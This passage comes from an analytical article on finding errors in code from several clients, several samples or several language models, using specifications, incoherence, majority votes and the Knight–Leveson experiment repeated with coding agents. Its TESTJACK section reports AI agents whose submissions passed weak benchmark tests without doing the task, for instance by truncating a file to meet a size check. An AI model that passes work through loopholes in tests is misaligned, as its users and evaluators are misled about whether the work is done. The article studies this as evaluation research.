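*SPECA* (Kamba and Sannai, 2026) looks for such mistakes by deriving checks from the specification itself. Its tool uses a language model to extract requirements, usually sentences with words such as MUST or SHOULD, and to find the code in each client that should satisfy them. It turns the requirements into a checklist and checks each client against it. When one client fails an item, the tool looks for the same fault in all the others. It can also generate tests for boundary cases, and a person reviews every finding.

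Kamba and Sannai entered SPECA in a public contest to find bugs in 11 clients before Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade. The organisers accepted 17 of their 54 submissions, or 31%, compared with 28% across the contest. But 16 of the 17 were in the lowest category, for improvements with no direct effect on security, and SPECA found none of the contest's seven most serious bugs.

The 37 rejected submissions had the following causes:

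| Cause | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Wrong assumption about what an attacker could do or what was in scope | 21 |
| Already known or reported | 8 |
| Error in reasoning or in reading the code | 5 |
| Unrelated to the upgrade | 3 |

Most of the first group came from one mistake in the instructions to the model, which described data from the execution client as untrustworthy, although entrants were supposed to trust it under the contest rules. A reviewer spent about 10 minutes on each report and another 30 on those that were submitted. At that rate, reviewing the 54 submissions took 36 hours, or just over two hours per accepted finding, not counting time spent on reports that the reviewer dropped earlier.

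Thirteen of the 17 accepted findings came from taking a fault found in one client and looking for it in the others. Kamba and Sannai take this as a sign that teams misread the same requirements, and suggest that AI coding tools may be making clients more alike. The figure partly reflects their method, since searching for copies of known faults tends to find them. Kamba and Sannai also cite Knight and Leveson's experiment as evidence that ambiguous specifications cause shared failures, although Knight and Leveson did not attribute the failures to ambiguity.

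SPECA also did not demonstrate the ability that motivated it, which was finding mistakes that every client shares. None of the 17 findings showed such a mistake, because none was accepted in Geth or Lighthouse. A misreading common to all execution clients would have to include Geth, and one common to all consensus clients would have to include Lighthouse.

A later version did better. Kamba, Murakami and Sannai (2026), in *Beyond Code Reasoning*, had the model try to prove that the code satisfied each requirement and report any point where the proof failed. In early trials, when the model was simply asked to find bugs, 88% of its reports were false alarms. On ten of the contest's programs, the new version automatically found 8 of the 15 bugs that the contest had rated above the lowest category. It found all 15 after experts added seven requirements by hand, but by then the contest had established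 which bugs were real. Computing cost between $27 and $41 for each of the 15 bugs.

This version also found a bug in a cryptographic library that several clients share. The library checks a batch of proofs using a number computed from a list. The specification called for the list without duplicates, but the library used the list with them. Clients that share the library can all accept the same bad proof, so comparing them would not reveal the bug. Kamba and colleagues report that no contest entrant found it, though Kamba and Sannai list an accepted contest finding about a weakness in the same routine.

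In a case similar to Holesky, another check required clients to take certain limits from an official schedule. Nimbus did so, but Grandine, Lighthouse and Prysm used their own defaults. A majority vote among these four would have marked Nimbus as wrong, but it passed the check, which was based on the specification's text.

The text can also be misread. Of the later version's 72 final findings, 24 were false alarms. Kamba and colleagues traced 16 false alarms in detail, including some that a filter had already removed. They found that two came from ambiguous passages that the model had interpreted differently from Ethereum's developers, and the filter had caught neither. Because the tool applies the same requirement to every client, a misreading at this stage can produce a false alarm in each one. It can also hide a real fault if the model and the programmers have misunderstood the text in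 the same way.

Both versions also rely on the specification being correct and complete, which EIP-6110 was not. A checklist based on it would have contained only the main network's deposit address, which Besu was using when Holesky split. Comparison exposed that fault because Erigon and Reth had the right address.

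## One model sampled many times: finding errors without a reference answer

Different teams wrote Ethereum's clients, but a single language model can also write many versions of a program, because its output is partly random and rarely the same twice for the same request. All the versions come from the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so they are about as closely related as separately written programs can be. They are also very cheap. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) paid about $9 for GPT-4o to write ten solutions to each of 426 programming exercises. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, their paper, studies how much such versions reveal about a model's errors when nobody has the right answers.

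### Why disagreement sets a minimum error rate

Suppose a model writes two programs for the same task, and a tester runs both on the same random input. Valentin and colleagues call the probability that the outputs differ the model's incoherence on that task. The tester can measure incoherence from the programs alone, but needs an oracle to measure the error rate, which is the probability that one program's output differs from the correct one.

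The two are related if every input has exactly one correct output. When two outputs differ, they cannot both be the correct one, so at least one program is wrong. The probability that at least one is wrong is no more than the sum of the probabilities for each. Both programs come from the same model, so each is wrong with the same probability E, and incoherence I satisfies

I ≤ E + E = 2E.

The error rate is therefore at least half the incoherence. If two samples differ on 10% of inputs, the model is wrong on at least 5%. Incoherence gives no upper limit on the error rate.

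Suppose a model writes the correct program 70% of the time and the same wrong program the other 30%. On inputs where the two programs' outputs differ, the error rate is 0.3, so incoherence can be at most 0.6. Two samples disagree when one is right and the other wrong, so incoherence is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If the wrong programs all gave different outputs, two samples would agree only when both were right, and incoherence would be 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. If the model wrote the same wrong program every time, its error rate on these inputs would be 1 and its incoherence would be 0.

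With a single recurring mistake, incoherence is the same whether the mistake is rare or nearly universal:

| Share of samples with the wrong program | Incoherence | Chance that ten samples include both programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 10% |
| 30% | 0.42 | 97% |
| 70% | 0.42 | 97% |
| 99% | 0.02 | 10% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

A tester who measures 0.42 knows that something is wrong, but not whether the model usually gets the task right. Assuming that the more common program is correct amounts to taking a vote.

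A language model is in effect the large population of programmers in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and its samples are independent draws from that population. The danger is that some inputs have a difficulty of 100%, so every sample fails on them.

### Sixteen models and two sets of exercises

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models, the newest from mid-2025, on two standard sets of short Python exercises, using 426 tasks from Google's MBPP and all 164 from OpenAI's HumanEval. Each task has a description, a reference solution and a few test inputs. Every model wrote ten programs per task. The researchers generated 1,000 inputs by altering the supplied ones, for example by adding 1 to a number or swapping two items in a list, and compared two randomly chosen programs on each. To measure the true error rate, they compared randomly chosen programs with the reference solution.

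A model's programs disagreed at least once on 69% of the MBPP tasks where the model made any error, and on 66% of such HumanEval tasks. When the programs never disagreed, the model was still wrong on an average of 19% of MBPP inputs, compared with 30% across all tasks. On HumanEval the figures were 5% and 11%. Agreement among ten samples was therefore some evidence of correctness, but on MBPP the expected error was only about a third lower when the samples agreed.

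In further runs with GPT-4o, two programs per task were enough to detect 40% of the erroneous MBPP tasks. Ten programs detected 72%, and fifty detected 81% at five times the cost of ten. On HumanEval, the rate rose from 70% with ten programs to 82% with fifty. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was far cheaper. Going from 0.2 to 1.0 raised detection on MBPP from 54% to about 80% with only ten programs. Using 10,000 inputs instead of 100 raised it only from 68% to 74%. The sampled programs evidently shared most of the missed errors, and more inputs cannot reveal shared errors.

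### Mistakes that a model repeats

The averages also hide a large difference between models:

| Model | Error rate, MBPP | Incoherence, MBPP | Erroneous tasks detected, MBPP | Erroneous tasks detected, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27% | 5% | 40% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 27% | 6% | 48% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 11% | 72% | 70% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 40% | 30% | 94% | 92% |

The first three models are wrong about equally often on MBPP, but the two Claude models repeat the same mistakes more often, so comparing their programs reveals fewer errors. LLaMA 3 8B, a small model, makes many mistakes but rarely the same one every time. The method did worst on some of the strongest models in the study.

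Richter and Papadakis (2026) examined the missed errors directly in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. One MBPP task asks for the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, fractional numbers and text. The benchmark's tests accept only the largest whole number, a restriction the task description does not mention. Every sample from Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number, whole or fractional, so all the samples were wrong in the same way and this was a silent failure.

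They counted such failures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and the open model Qwen3-32B, with ten programs per task. All ten programs behaved alike and were wrong on at least 3% of HumanEval tasks, 10–16% of MBPP tasks and 18–32% of the tasks they used from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. They used only contest problems that appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models cannot have memorised faulty solutions to them.

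Some of these "errors" are really specification bugs. In the largest-value task, the model's reading of the description is at least as natural as the one in the tests. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that a task's description may be ambiguous or its reference solution wrong, which could be one reason Claude 4 Opus's error rate is 27% on MBPP but 6% on HumanEval. The distinction makes little difference to a user, because the program still does something other than what the task's author wanted, without any warning.

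A model's programs vary more, on average, when the task description is vague. When Richter and Papadakis used versions of the tasks with ambiguous, missing or contradictory requirements, Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs disagreed nearly three times as much as on the originals. But silent failures also rose, to between 23% and 55% of MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the kind of defect in the description. Evidently, a model can interpret an ambiguous description the same way every time.

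Some tools ask the user a question when sampled programs disagree. Richter and Papadakis simulated one with GPT-4.1 mini on the ambiguous MBPP tasks. A second model, which was given the right answer, played the user. Whenever the sampled programs differed, the tool asked about the difference and tried again. The share of tasks solved rose from 36% to 51%, still well below the 76% for the original descriptions. Silent failures rose from 23% of tasks to 49%, so by the end every remaining error was silent. The questions concerned only points on which the programs differed. If two wrong programs treated an empty list differently, the answer resolved that difference but didn't correct the mistake they shared.

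More samples help up to a point. With GPT-4.1 mini, silent failures on the original MBPP tasks fell from 20% with five programs to 11% with ten and 8.5% with 25. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 matching samples to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of a model's programs would behave differently. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost more than $391 for 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even then, the tester would know only that the model is consistent. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026), Wei, Dong and colleagues found that disagreement among several different models tracks correctness better than disagreement among samples from one model, though different models can also make the same mistakes.

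### When two correct programs disagree

Valentin and colleagues write that their method never produces false positives. This follows from the proof, but the proof assumes that each task has exactly one correct behaviour.

Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, describe a contest problem with more than one correct answer. A program receives a text containing question marks and must replace each with a letter, so that the letters of a second text appear in the first in the right order. If the first text is "??" and the second is "a", there are 51 correct answers, including "aa" and "ab". Two correct programs may well print different ones, and a tester who compares them would then report an error that does not exist.

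The inequality still holds if "error" means departing from the reference solution, so that a program that prints "ab" is wrong whenever the reference prints "aa". But this is not what a user means by an error, and a user who had a reference solution would not need to measure incoherence. The same problem arises when a specification has a gap, as with rounding 2.5 in the first section. The altered inputs can create more such cases, because adding or subtracting 10 might give a negative number to a function that the description defines only for positive ones. The programs may then differ without breaking any rule.

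Multiple correct answers also make voting less reliable, because correct programs split their votes among them. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) proves that if an input has up to ℓ correct answers, the most common answer can be wrong only if at least 1/(ℓ + 1) of the votes are wrong. That threshold is half the votes with one correct answer, a third with two, and less than 2% with 51.

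Voting fails on the question-mark problem even without this effect. GPT-4o solved it in about 7% of samples, while one wrong program made up 23%. That program did not move on to the next letter of the second text after finding a match. Dai and colleagues also had GPT-4o write a rule for recognising valid answers. In 73% of samples, the rule was loose enough to accept the wrong program as well as the right one.

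They have the model solve a different problem whose answers must be consistent with the original's. One set of programs lists every valid replacement for a given pair of texts. Another set takes the first text and a completed text, and lists every second text that could have led to that completion. Given "??" and the completed text "ab", for example, it should return "a", "b" and "ab". If a program from the first set and one from the second are consistent on many inputs, the tool uses the first to check candidate solutions to the original problem. A model that makes a mistake in one direction is unlikely to make the corresponding mistake in the other, because the two need different algorithms. This is the forced diversity of Littlewood and Miller, applied to a single author. On contest problems the method raised the probability of choosing a correct program by 16% over the other methods tested,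 and on the question-mark problem it selected the 7% solution.

### Ranking models by their consistency

Valentin and colleagues also ranked the 16 models by incoherence and compared this ranking with one based on the reference solutions. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. They conclude that incoherence can reliably replace tests with known answers when ranking models.

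Those rankings count the tasks on which any of a model's programs failed, or any two of them disagreed. Both counts rise when a model's programs vary more, since a more varied set is more likely to include at least one failure. The agreement is weaker when the models are ranked instead by average error rate and average incoherence, both of which the paper lists. The rank correlation is then 0.88 on HumanEval but only 0.57 on MBPP. On MBPP, LLaMA 4 Maverick ranks third out of 16 by incoherence but eleventh by error rate, while DeepSeek-V3 has the second-lowest error rate but ranks tenth by incoherence.

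Developers had no reason to make these models appear consistent. If incoherence became a common way to rank models, developers could improve their models' scores by training them to give the same answer repeatedly, and a model that answered every task with the same empty program would rank first.

Training for agreement is already an active research topic. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen3 model write many programs for each LiveCodeBench task and rewarded only those whose outputs matched the consensus. In one training run, the share of correct programs rose from 31% to 37%, but the share of tasks with at least one correct program out of 64 fell from 49% to 45%. This second share also fell in the other three runs. The margins of error are about four points, so the fall may be partly chance. The gap between the two shares shrank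 from 18 points to 8, which suggests that the programs had become more alike.

Choosing the consensus program without any training solved 41% of tasks, and training did not improve on that. Launer and colleagues attribute this to the model often agreeing on wrong solutions, which also earned rewards. Incoherence would probably have fallen more than the error rate, so a ranking based on incoherence would have exaggerated the improvement.

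### Test answers decided by vote

Developers also use agreement to produce answers for judging other programs. Models learn to program partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and is rewarded if its program passes the tests. This requires a great many tasks with known answers. A language model can invent the tasks, but they come without reference solutions.

*rStar-Coder* (2025) describes a method called mutual verification:

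1. GPT-4o writes two small programs for each problem. One generates inputs of a chosen size, and the other checks that an input obeys the problem's limits.

2. The researchers run the generator at sizes from 1 to 100,000 and keep the valid inputs.

3. The model QwQ-32B writes 16 solutions, which all run on the same 50 or more inputs.

4. If at least 60% of the solutions give identical outputs on the whole set of inputs, those outputs become the test answers. Otherwise the researchers discard the problem. For problems based on difficult contest tasks, 40% is enough.

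*rStar-Coder* kept about 381,000 of 1.57 million invented problems. The justification for relying on agreement between solutions is that wrong solutions tend to go wrong in different ways, while correct ones give the same outputs. N-version programming rested on a similar conjecture but used separate teams instead of one model.

The researchers checked the method on 64 problems for which they had correct solutions. Running the programs and taking the majority's output gave the right answer for 96.8% of 3,150 inputs, compared with only 12.7% when GPT-4o wrote the expected outputs directly. But human experts had written these 64 problems, and the method is meant to label invented ones, which are more likely to be unclear or impossible.

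The distribution of the wrong answers, of which there were about 100, also matters. If they all belonged to two of the 64 problems, each of which has 50 tests, the other 62 would have no wrong answers. If they were spread at random, only about one problem in five would have none. Shared misunderstandings would tend to concentrate them in a few problems, because a majority that has misread a problem is likely to be wrong on many inputs.

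The lower threshold for hard problems is easier for a recurring mistake to reach. Suppose 16 solutions come from a model that makes one particular mistake 23% of the time, as GPT-4o did on the question-mark problem. The 60% rule requires ten matching solutions, and the chance that at least ten contain the mistake is less than one in a thousand. The 40% rule requires only seven, which raises the chance to about 5%. Correct solutions that make up only 7% of the samples would almost never reach either threshold.

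*X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used two models to write the solutions, to reduce the effect of either model's tendencies. On existing contest problems, a vote among eight solutions gave the right output 94.7% of the time. When people checked 150 of the paper's invented tasks, only 135 were well defined, and the test answers were right for 131 (87.3%). So the test answers were wrong for at least four well-defined tasks. The two percentages may not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that accuracy on existing problems overstates accuracy on invented ones.

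That was after Wu and colleagues had also removed the 37% of tasks on which GPT-5 passed none of the tests, assuming that the descriptions were ambiguous or incomplete. GPT-5 may have been right on some of these tasks and the majority wrong. Removing them is sensible either way, but the filter cannot remove a task on which GPT-5 makes the same mistake as the majority.

Better-chosen inputs can separate programs that agree on easy cases. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) found that inputs a model designed to separate programs made votes much more accurate than random inputs did. On one set of olympiad problems, the model's inputs did better than the official test inputs.

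### What a wrong majority does to the scores

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks whose answers were decided by vote, and the majority was wrong on five. Model A solves those five and 90 of the other 95. Model B solves the same 90 but makes the majority's mistake on the five. A has solved five more tasks than B but scores 90, while B scores 95, the same as a perfect model would. Such a benchmark favours models that resemble the ones that voted, and the distortion matters most when the best models are close to perfect.

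Taking more votes from the same model does not correct this. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model judged whether coding work met particular criteria. For about 20% of the criteria, the model was wrong in most of nine attempts. A single judgment on these was right 10.5% of the time, a majority of three 6.5% and a majority of seven 2.4%. (A majority of nine was never right, by definition.) On the other 80%, more votes brought accuracy close to 100%. Overall accuracy can therefore rise at first as votes are added and then fall.

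In training, a wrong answer rewards programs that make the same mistake and penalises correct ones. Training can still work with a modest number of wrong answers. Training on the *rStar-Coder* data, which also included human-written problems, raised a small Qwen model's score on LiveCodeBench from 17% to 57%. Neither project's votes decided LiveCodeBench's answers, so this improvement does not come from the model learning its teachers' mistakes. Wrong answers matter more in a benchmark, because people use it to compare models whose scores may differ by only a few points.

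### Auditing a benchmark against its reference solution

Many coding benchmarks have a reference solution written by people, which avoids the need for a vote, but their tests can still be too weak. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 4,487 programs and patches by recent AI agents that had passed the tests of five benchmarks. They concluded that 34.4% did not do what the task required. In one task, the tests checked that a compressed file was smaller than another but never tried to open it. One agent's program cut the end off the file when it was too large, which made it unreadable.

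Comparing each submission with the reference solution would produce many false alarms, because a reference makes many choices that the task leaves open. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier study of this kind in which reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing patches as incorrect. Yao and colleagues therefore use the task description to decide what to test. An AI agent lists the requirements in the description, looks for ones the submission may violate, and writes tests for them. It keeps a test only if the reference solution passes and the submission fails. A second agent then checks that the description requires the behaviour.

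This works if the reference solution does everything the description requires. If it does not, the audit discards the tests that would expose the problem. Suppose the task is to round numbers to the nearest whole number, and the reference uses the faulty recipe from the first section, which turns −2.7 into −2. An agent that reads the description may write a correct test expecting −3. The reference fails it, so the audit discards the test, and every submission with the same fault is still counted as correct. Yao and colleagues recognise this and exclude such tasks from their method, since the remedy is to repair the task. The audit also examines only submissions that passed the original tests. If those tests contain the reference's mistake, a correct submission has already failed them, so the audit does not examine it.

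The audit relies on agreement between models in one place, when it judges requirements that are missing from the description but seem obvious to its author. To decide whether a reader could have known about such a requirement, Yao and colleagues look at how the tested models behaved. If more than half of the models usually ignored it, they blame the description and do not count the submissions as wrong. They point out that models may ignore a clear requirement because tests seldom reward it, or because they all misread the task in the same way, as in Richter and Papadakis's experiments. In those cases the rule excuses a mistake that most of the models share. Requirements that the description states still count, however many models ignore them.

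One can also change the specification to fit the reference. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) wrote specifications for 165 existing applications from the applications' tests. They had agents write programs and tests from each specification, compared the results with the original application, and attributed each failure to the agent or the specification. They corrected the specification and repeated the process until it caused fewer than 5% of the failures of generated tests. This removes gaps that would make the benchmark unfair, but if the original application has a bug that its tests treat as correct, the specification will come to require that bug.

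The finished benchmark measures how well agents can test a program from its specification alone. The researchers made altered copies of each application, most of which broke a single requirement, and counted how many the agents' tests detected. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, detected 55%, although its own programs passed 92% of the original tests. Giving agents a working copy of the application did not improve detection. They could look up the right output for any input, but they still did not try the inputs on which the altered copies failed.

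## The Knight–Leveson experiment repeated with coding agents

Samples from one model tend to repeat that model's mistakes, so a developer might collect programs from several companies' models. In June 2026 Ron and colleagues measured how independently such programs fail. They gave coding agents the specification of the launch interceptor, a small anti-missile program that Knight and Leveson's students had written. They then ran the agents' programs on a million random inputs.

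### 69 attempts in three languages

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that lets the model read files, write code and run it. Ron and colleagues used five harnesses: Claude Code with Anthropic's models, Codex with OpenAI's, Gemini with Google's, Cursor with its own Composer models, and OpenCode with Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. They ran 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model wrote the program once in Python, once in Rust and once in Pascal, the language the students had used, for a total of 69 attempts.

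The agents received the 1986 specification word for word, 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs, and the routine that compares numbers to six significant digits. A short prompt described the file formats but suggested no algorithm. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, and 48 of the 69 did. In 12 of the other 21 cases the agent produced no usable program, in five the program crashed as soon as it ran, and in four it gave a wrong answer. According to Shape of Code, the agents had no chance to repair a program that failed.

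| Harness | Passed | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Code | 13 | 15 |
| Codex | 11 | 15 |
| OpenCode | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini | 8 | 15 |

The 200 tests removed badly broken programs, but a program that fails on one input in a hundred still has a 13% chance of passing all of them.

Ron and colleagues wrote a reference implementation in Python to use as an oracle and checked it with 82 tests of their own. They counted failures the way Knight and Leveson had, over all 241 output values.

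### 429 joint failures

Of the 48 versions, 27 never failed, including all 11 from Codex. Two failed on 10 to 99 inputs, and 18 failed on 100 to 1,000. The worst version, which was lucky to pass the 200 tests, failed on 10,469.

Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs. If they had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large (z = 29). The excess was greater among versions in the same language. Among the 17 Rust versions, two or more failed together on 419 inputs, compared with about 5 expected. The number was also 419 among the Python versions and among the Pascal versions.

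Ron and colleagues also calculated the error correlation for each of the 210 pairs in which both versions failed at least once. In 121 pairs the correlation was 1, so the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs out of a million. In 81 of these 121 pairs the programs were in different languages, and in 87 they came from different harnesses.

In a thread about another project a week before the paper appeared, members of a system safety mailing list had discussed what to expect. Jones (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, argued that mixing models and programming languages would reduce common mistakes. Thomas (2026), in the same thread, worried that several language models might share weaknesses, much as people who learned programming in the same way do. On this task Thomas's worry was justified, and changing the programming language made little difference. Brilliant,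 Knight and Leveson (1990) had similarly concluded from the students' faults that minor changes in how people develop software would not do much to prevent correlated failures.

### The circle through three points

Most of the faulty programs went wrong on two of the 15 launch conditions. Condition 9 holds if at least one group of three radar echoes, a set number of places apart in the list, cannot fit inside or on a circle of a given radius. Condition 14 requires the same, and also a group that fits inside a circle of a second radius.

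To decide whether three points fit, a program needs the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the agents' programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. The two circles are often but not always identical. LEDA's *Extremal Circles*, a guide to a geometry library, explains that the smallest circle around a set of points may have three of them on its edge or only two. If three points form a triangle with an angle greater than 90 degrees, only two of them lie on the edge of the smallest circle. The longest side is then the diameter, and the third point lies inside.

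The smallest circle containing the points (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 2) has a radius of 4. The first two points are 8 apart, so no smaller circle can contain both. A circle of radius 4 centred at (4, 0) contains them and also the third point, which is 2 from its centre. The circumcircle has a radius of 5, because its centre, (4, −3), is exactly 5 from all three points.

A program that uses the circumcircle gives the following answers:

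| Radius in the input | Do the points fit? | Faulty program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | no |
| 4.5 | yes | no |
| 6 | yes | yes |

The program is wrong only when the input radius lies between 4 and 5. If the third point moves up to (4, 4), the triangle has a right angle, the smallest circle and the circumcircle coincide, and the mistake has no effect. If the point moves down to (4, 1), the smallest circle stays the same but the circumcircle's radius grows to 8.5, so the program is wrong for any radius between 4 and 8.5.

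Ron and colleagues print part of a faulty Pascal program by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program first checks that no two points are further apart than the circle's diameter. The example passes because a radius of 4.5 gives a diameter of 9. For a triangle with an angle above 90 degrees, this check is sufficient, but the program also computes the circumcircle and rejects the points because the circumcircle's radius, 5, is more than 4.5.

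The error masking that Bishop described hides some of these wrong answers, because condition 9 still holds if another group really is too spread out. Masking may also explain why the faulty Rust programs failed on conditions 9 and 14 but never on condition 2, which applies the same test to three consecutive points. A list always contains more groups of consecutive points than groups of points far apart in the list, so one of the consecutive groups is more likely to really be too spread out and mask the error.

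In their introduction, Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. But their analysis of the faults describes the circle mistake as an incorrect shortcut, which doesn't support that explanation. The geometry is easy to get wrong, but the specification clearly asks whether three points can be "contained within or on a circle" of a given radius. No reading of those words requires the circle to pass through all three.

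The rarer faults included an incorrect formula for a circle's radius and missing checks for lists with too few points. Some code measured the distance to a line segment when the specification required the distance to the whole line.

### Two permitted ways to measure an angle

Conditions 3 and 10 do contain a specification bug, described in the first section, which leaves open whether to measure the inside or the outside angle. Each condition holds if three points form an angle less than π − ε or greater than π + ε, where ε is part of the input. The glossary in Knight and Leveson's specification permits measuring the angle in either direction, "because of the way the LIC's are defined" (LICs are the launch conditions).

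The choice matters because rounding to six significant digits keeps more decimal places in a small number than in a large one. Suppose ε is 3 and the inside angle is 0.141591. The threshold π − 3 is 0.141593, so the angle is smaller and the condition holds. A program that measures the outside angle gets 6.141594 and compares it with π + 3, or 6.141593. Both round to 6.14159, so the program treats them as equal and evaluates the condition as false.

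The reference implementation used the inside angle, while programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro used the outside angle, which the glossary allowed. Ron and colleagues counted these programs as failing whenever the two methods gave different answers. The disagreement revealed an ambiguity that Knight and Leveson had not reported.

### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions. They counted a group as failing on an input if at least two of its members failed. Single versions failed on an average of 387 inputs, and groups on an average of 131. Sixty-eight percent of the groups (11,844) never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, while the worst single version failed on 10,469.

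Ron and colleagues call this "the strongest evidence to date" that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. How useful it is depends on which failures the votes removed. They do not give a breakdown, so the one below is an inference from their published totals.

The number 419 appears as the count of joint failures in all three languages and again as the worst result for any group of three. So suppose that 18 versions contain the circle mistake, that all 18 fail on the same 419 inputs, and that the other 30 are right on those inputs. A group of three then fails on them if at least two of its members are among the 18. There are 153 ways to choose two of the 18, and 30 ways to add a version without the mistake, which gives 4,590 groups. Another 816 groups consist entirely of faulty versions. The total is 5,406 groups, and the average number of failures per group is

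5,406 × 419 / 17,296 ≈ 130.96.

The published average is 130.99. The small difference would disappear if two other versions failed together on 10 further inputs, which would also explain why there were 429 joint failures rather than 419. Those two versions and any one of the other 46 would form a group of three that fails on the 10 inputs. Including these 46 groups raises the average to 130.99 and leaves 17,296 − 5,406 − 46 = 11,844 groups that never fail, which also matches the published number. The two versions are probably the ones by Gemini 3.1 Pro that measured the outside angle.

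The error correlations provide a separate check. If 16 of the 18 versions fail on the 419 inputs and nowhere else, they form 120 pairs with a correlation of exactly 1. The two versions that share 10 inputs form another such pair, which gives the 121 that Ron and colleagues report. The other two of the 18 must have further faults, which bring their totals to about 969 failures for one and 10,469 for the other. One last version fails on about 435 inputs where no other version does. These figures also match the paper's average for single versions and the number of joint failures expected under independence.

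The figures for each language suggest that the circle mistake was in eight Rust programs, five Python programs and five Pascal programs. Harnesses from different companies produced programs with the mistake. All four harnesses other than Codex must have contributed to the 16 identical versions. If only three had, at least 35 of the perfectly correlated pairs would have consisted of two programs from the same harness, but there were only 34 such pairs.

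Shape of Code gives slightly different counts of joint failures within each language, between 424 and 426. The reconstruction therefore fits the figures in the paper but may not fit every version of the data.

### Silent failures and wrong majorities

On this reading, the groups of three behave as follows on the 419 inputs, provided that faulty versions give identical wrong outputs:

| Versions with the circle mistake | Groups | What comparison shows | Result of the vote |
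|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 816 | nothing | wrong |
| 2 | 4,590 | a disagreement | wrong |
| 1 | 7,830 | a disagreement | right |
| 0 | 4,060 | nothing | right |

A vote gives the right answer in 59% of the 13,236 groups with at least one faulty version. Comparing the outputs exposes the mistake in 94% of them, because only one version has to be right. In 540 (78%) of the 693 pairs with at least one faulty version, the other version does not have the mistake, so comparing their outputs would expose it. A tester with such a pair would need about 7,150 random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing the disagreement, and could then correct the program instead of relying on a vote.

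Ron and colleagues counted failures without checking whether wrong outputs matched, so the figure of 816 silent failures rests on the assumption that they did. This is plausible because each launch condition is either true or false, so two programs that get the same conditions wrong on an input also produce the same 241 values, as long as the rest of their code is correct. But one program might have got condition 9 wrong on an input where another got condition 14 wrong. The two versions with additional faults might also have differed from the others on some of the 419 inputs. Comparison would then have exposed some of the 816 failures, so that figure is an upper limit.

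Differing wrong outputs might also help a vote taken separately on each of the 241 values, since two programs that are wrong about different values can each be outvoted. Knight and Leveson report in their reply to their critics that they repeated their own votes this way and got the same results.

The reconstruction also shows which failures voting removed. Eighteen of the 48 versions made the mistake that causes failures on the 419 shared inputs, so the average version failed on 157 of them. It also failed on about 230 other inputs, because of faults that only one version had. Voting reduced the 230 failures to almost nothing, but the 157 only to 131.

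More than half of all the failures came from the worst version. Without it, the average would have been 173 failures for a single version and 123 for a group of three, so voting would have reduced failures by a factor of 1.4 instead of three. Voting does protect a developer who doesn't know in advance which version is the bad one. But a longer acceptance test would also have caught that version, since it failed on about one input in a hundred.

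Using larger groups would reduce errors only slowly. With 18 faulty versions out of 48, the error rate on the shared inputs is 37.5% for a single version, 31% for a majority vote of three and 27% for a majority vote of five.

### Students and agents

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', on an average of 387 inputs in a million compared with about 700, and 27 of 48 never failed compared with 6 of 27. These rates are not directly comparable, because the inputs were chosen differently. Knight and Leveson generated theirs to match what engineers at Boeing considered realistic for such a system, while Ron and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from the range of possible values. A fault that appears only when a radius lies between 4 and 5 may cause many failures under one scheme and few under the other. Shape of Code adds that later experiments with human programmers also had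 much lower error rates than the one in 1986, so the students in that experiment may not be representative of human programmers.

After voting, the students' programs became the more reliable. Groups of three failed on an average of 37 inputs per million, compared with 131 for the agents' programs. Voting reduced the failure rate by a factor of 19 for the students' programs and three for the agents'. These ratios are safer to compare than the failure rates because each ratio compares single versions with groups on the same inputs, but they still depend on which faults those inputs trigger.

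One published figure seems to point the other way because of how joint failures are counted. They were about ten times as frequent as independence predicts in 1986 but only 3.7 times as frequent in 2026, which makes agents look more independent than students. However, an input counts once whether two versions fail on it or 18 do, so when many versions share a mistake, each additional one raises the expected number of joint failures without raising the observed number.

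Counting pairs of failing versions avoids this. An input on which 18 versions fail contains 153 pairs. Knight and Leveson's figures give 4,550 failing pairs, 36 times the roughly 128 that independence predicts. The reconstruction gives 64,117 for the agents, about 550 times the predicted 116. By this measure the agents' programs were much less independent than the students', although nearly all of the excess comes from a single mistake, and another specification might not have produced anything similar.

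Many of the students' joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, while the agents' came mostly from one error repeated across programs. A repeated error is easier to fix, because someone who finds it in one program knows what to look for in the others.

### How far the result extends

The launch interceptor is one small program with a lot of geometry. Other tasks might produce more or fewer shared mistakes, depending on how many tempting shortcuts they offer. Newer models may also have learned to avoid the shortcut in the launch interceptor task.

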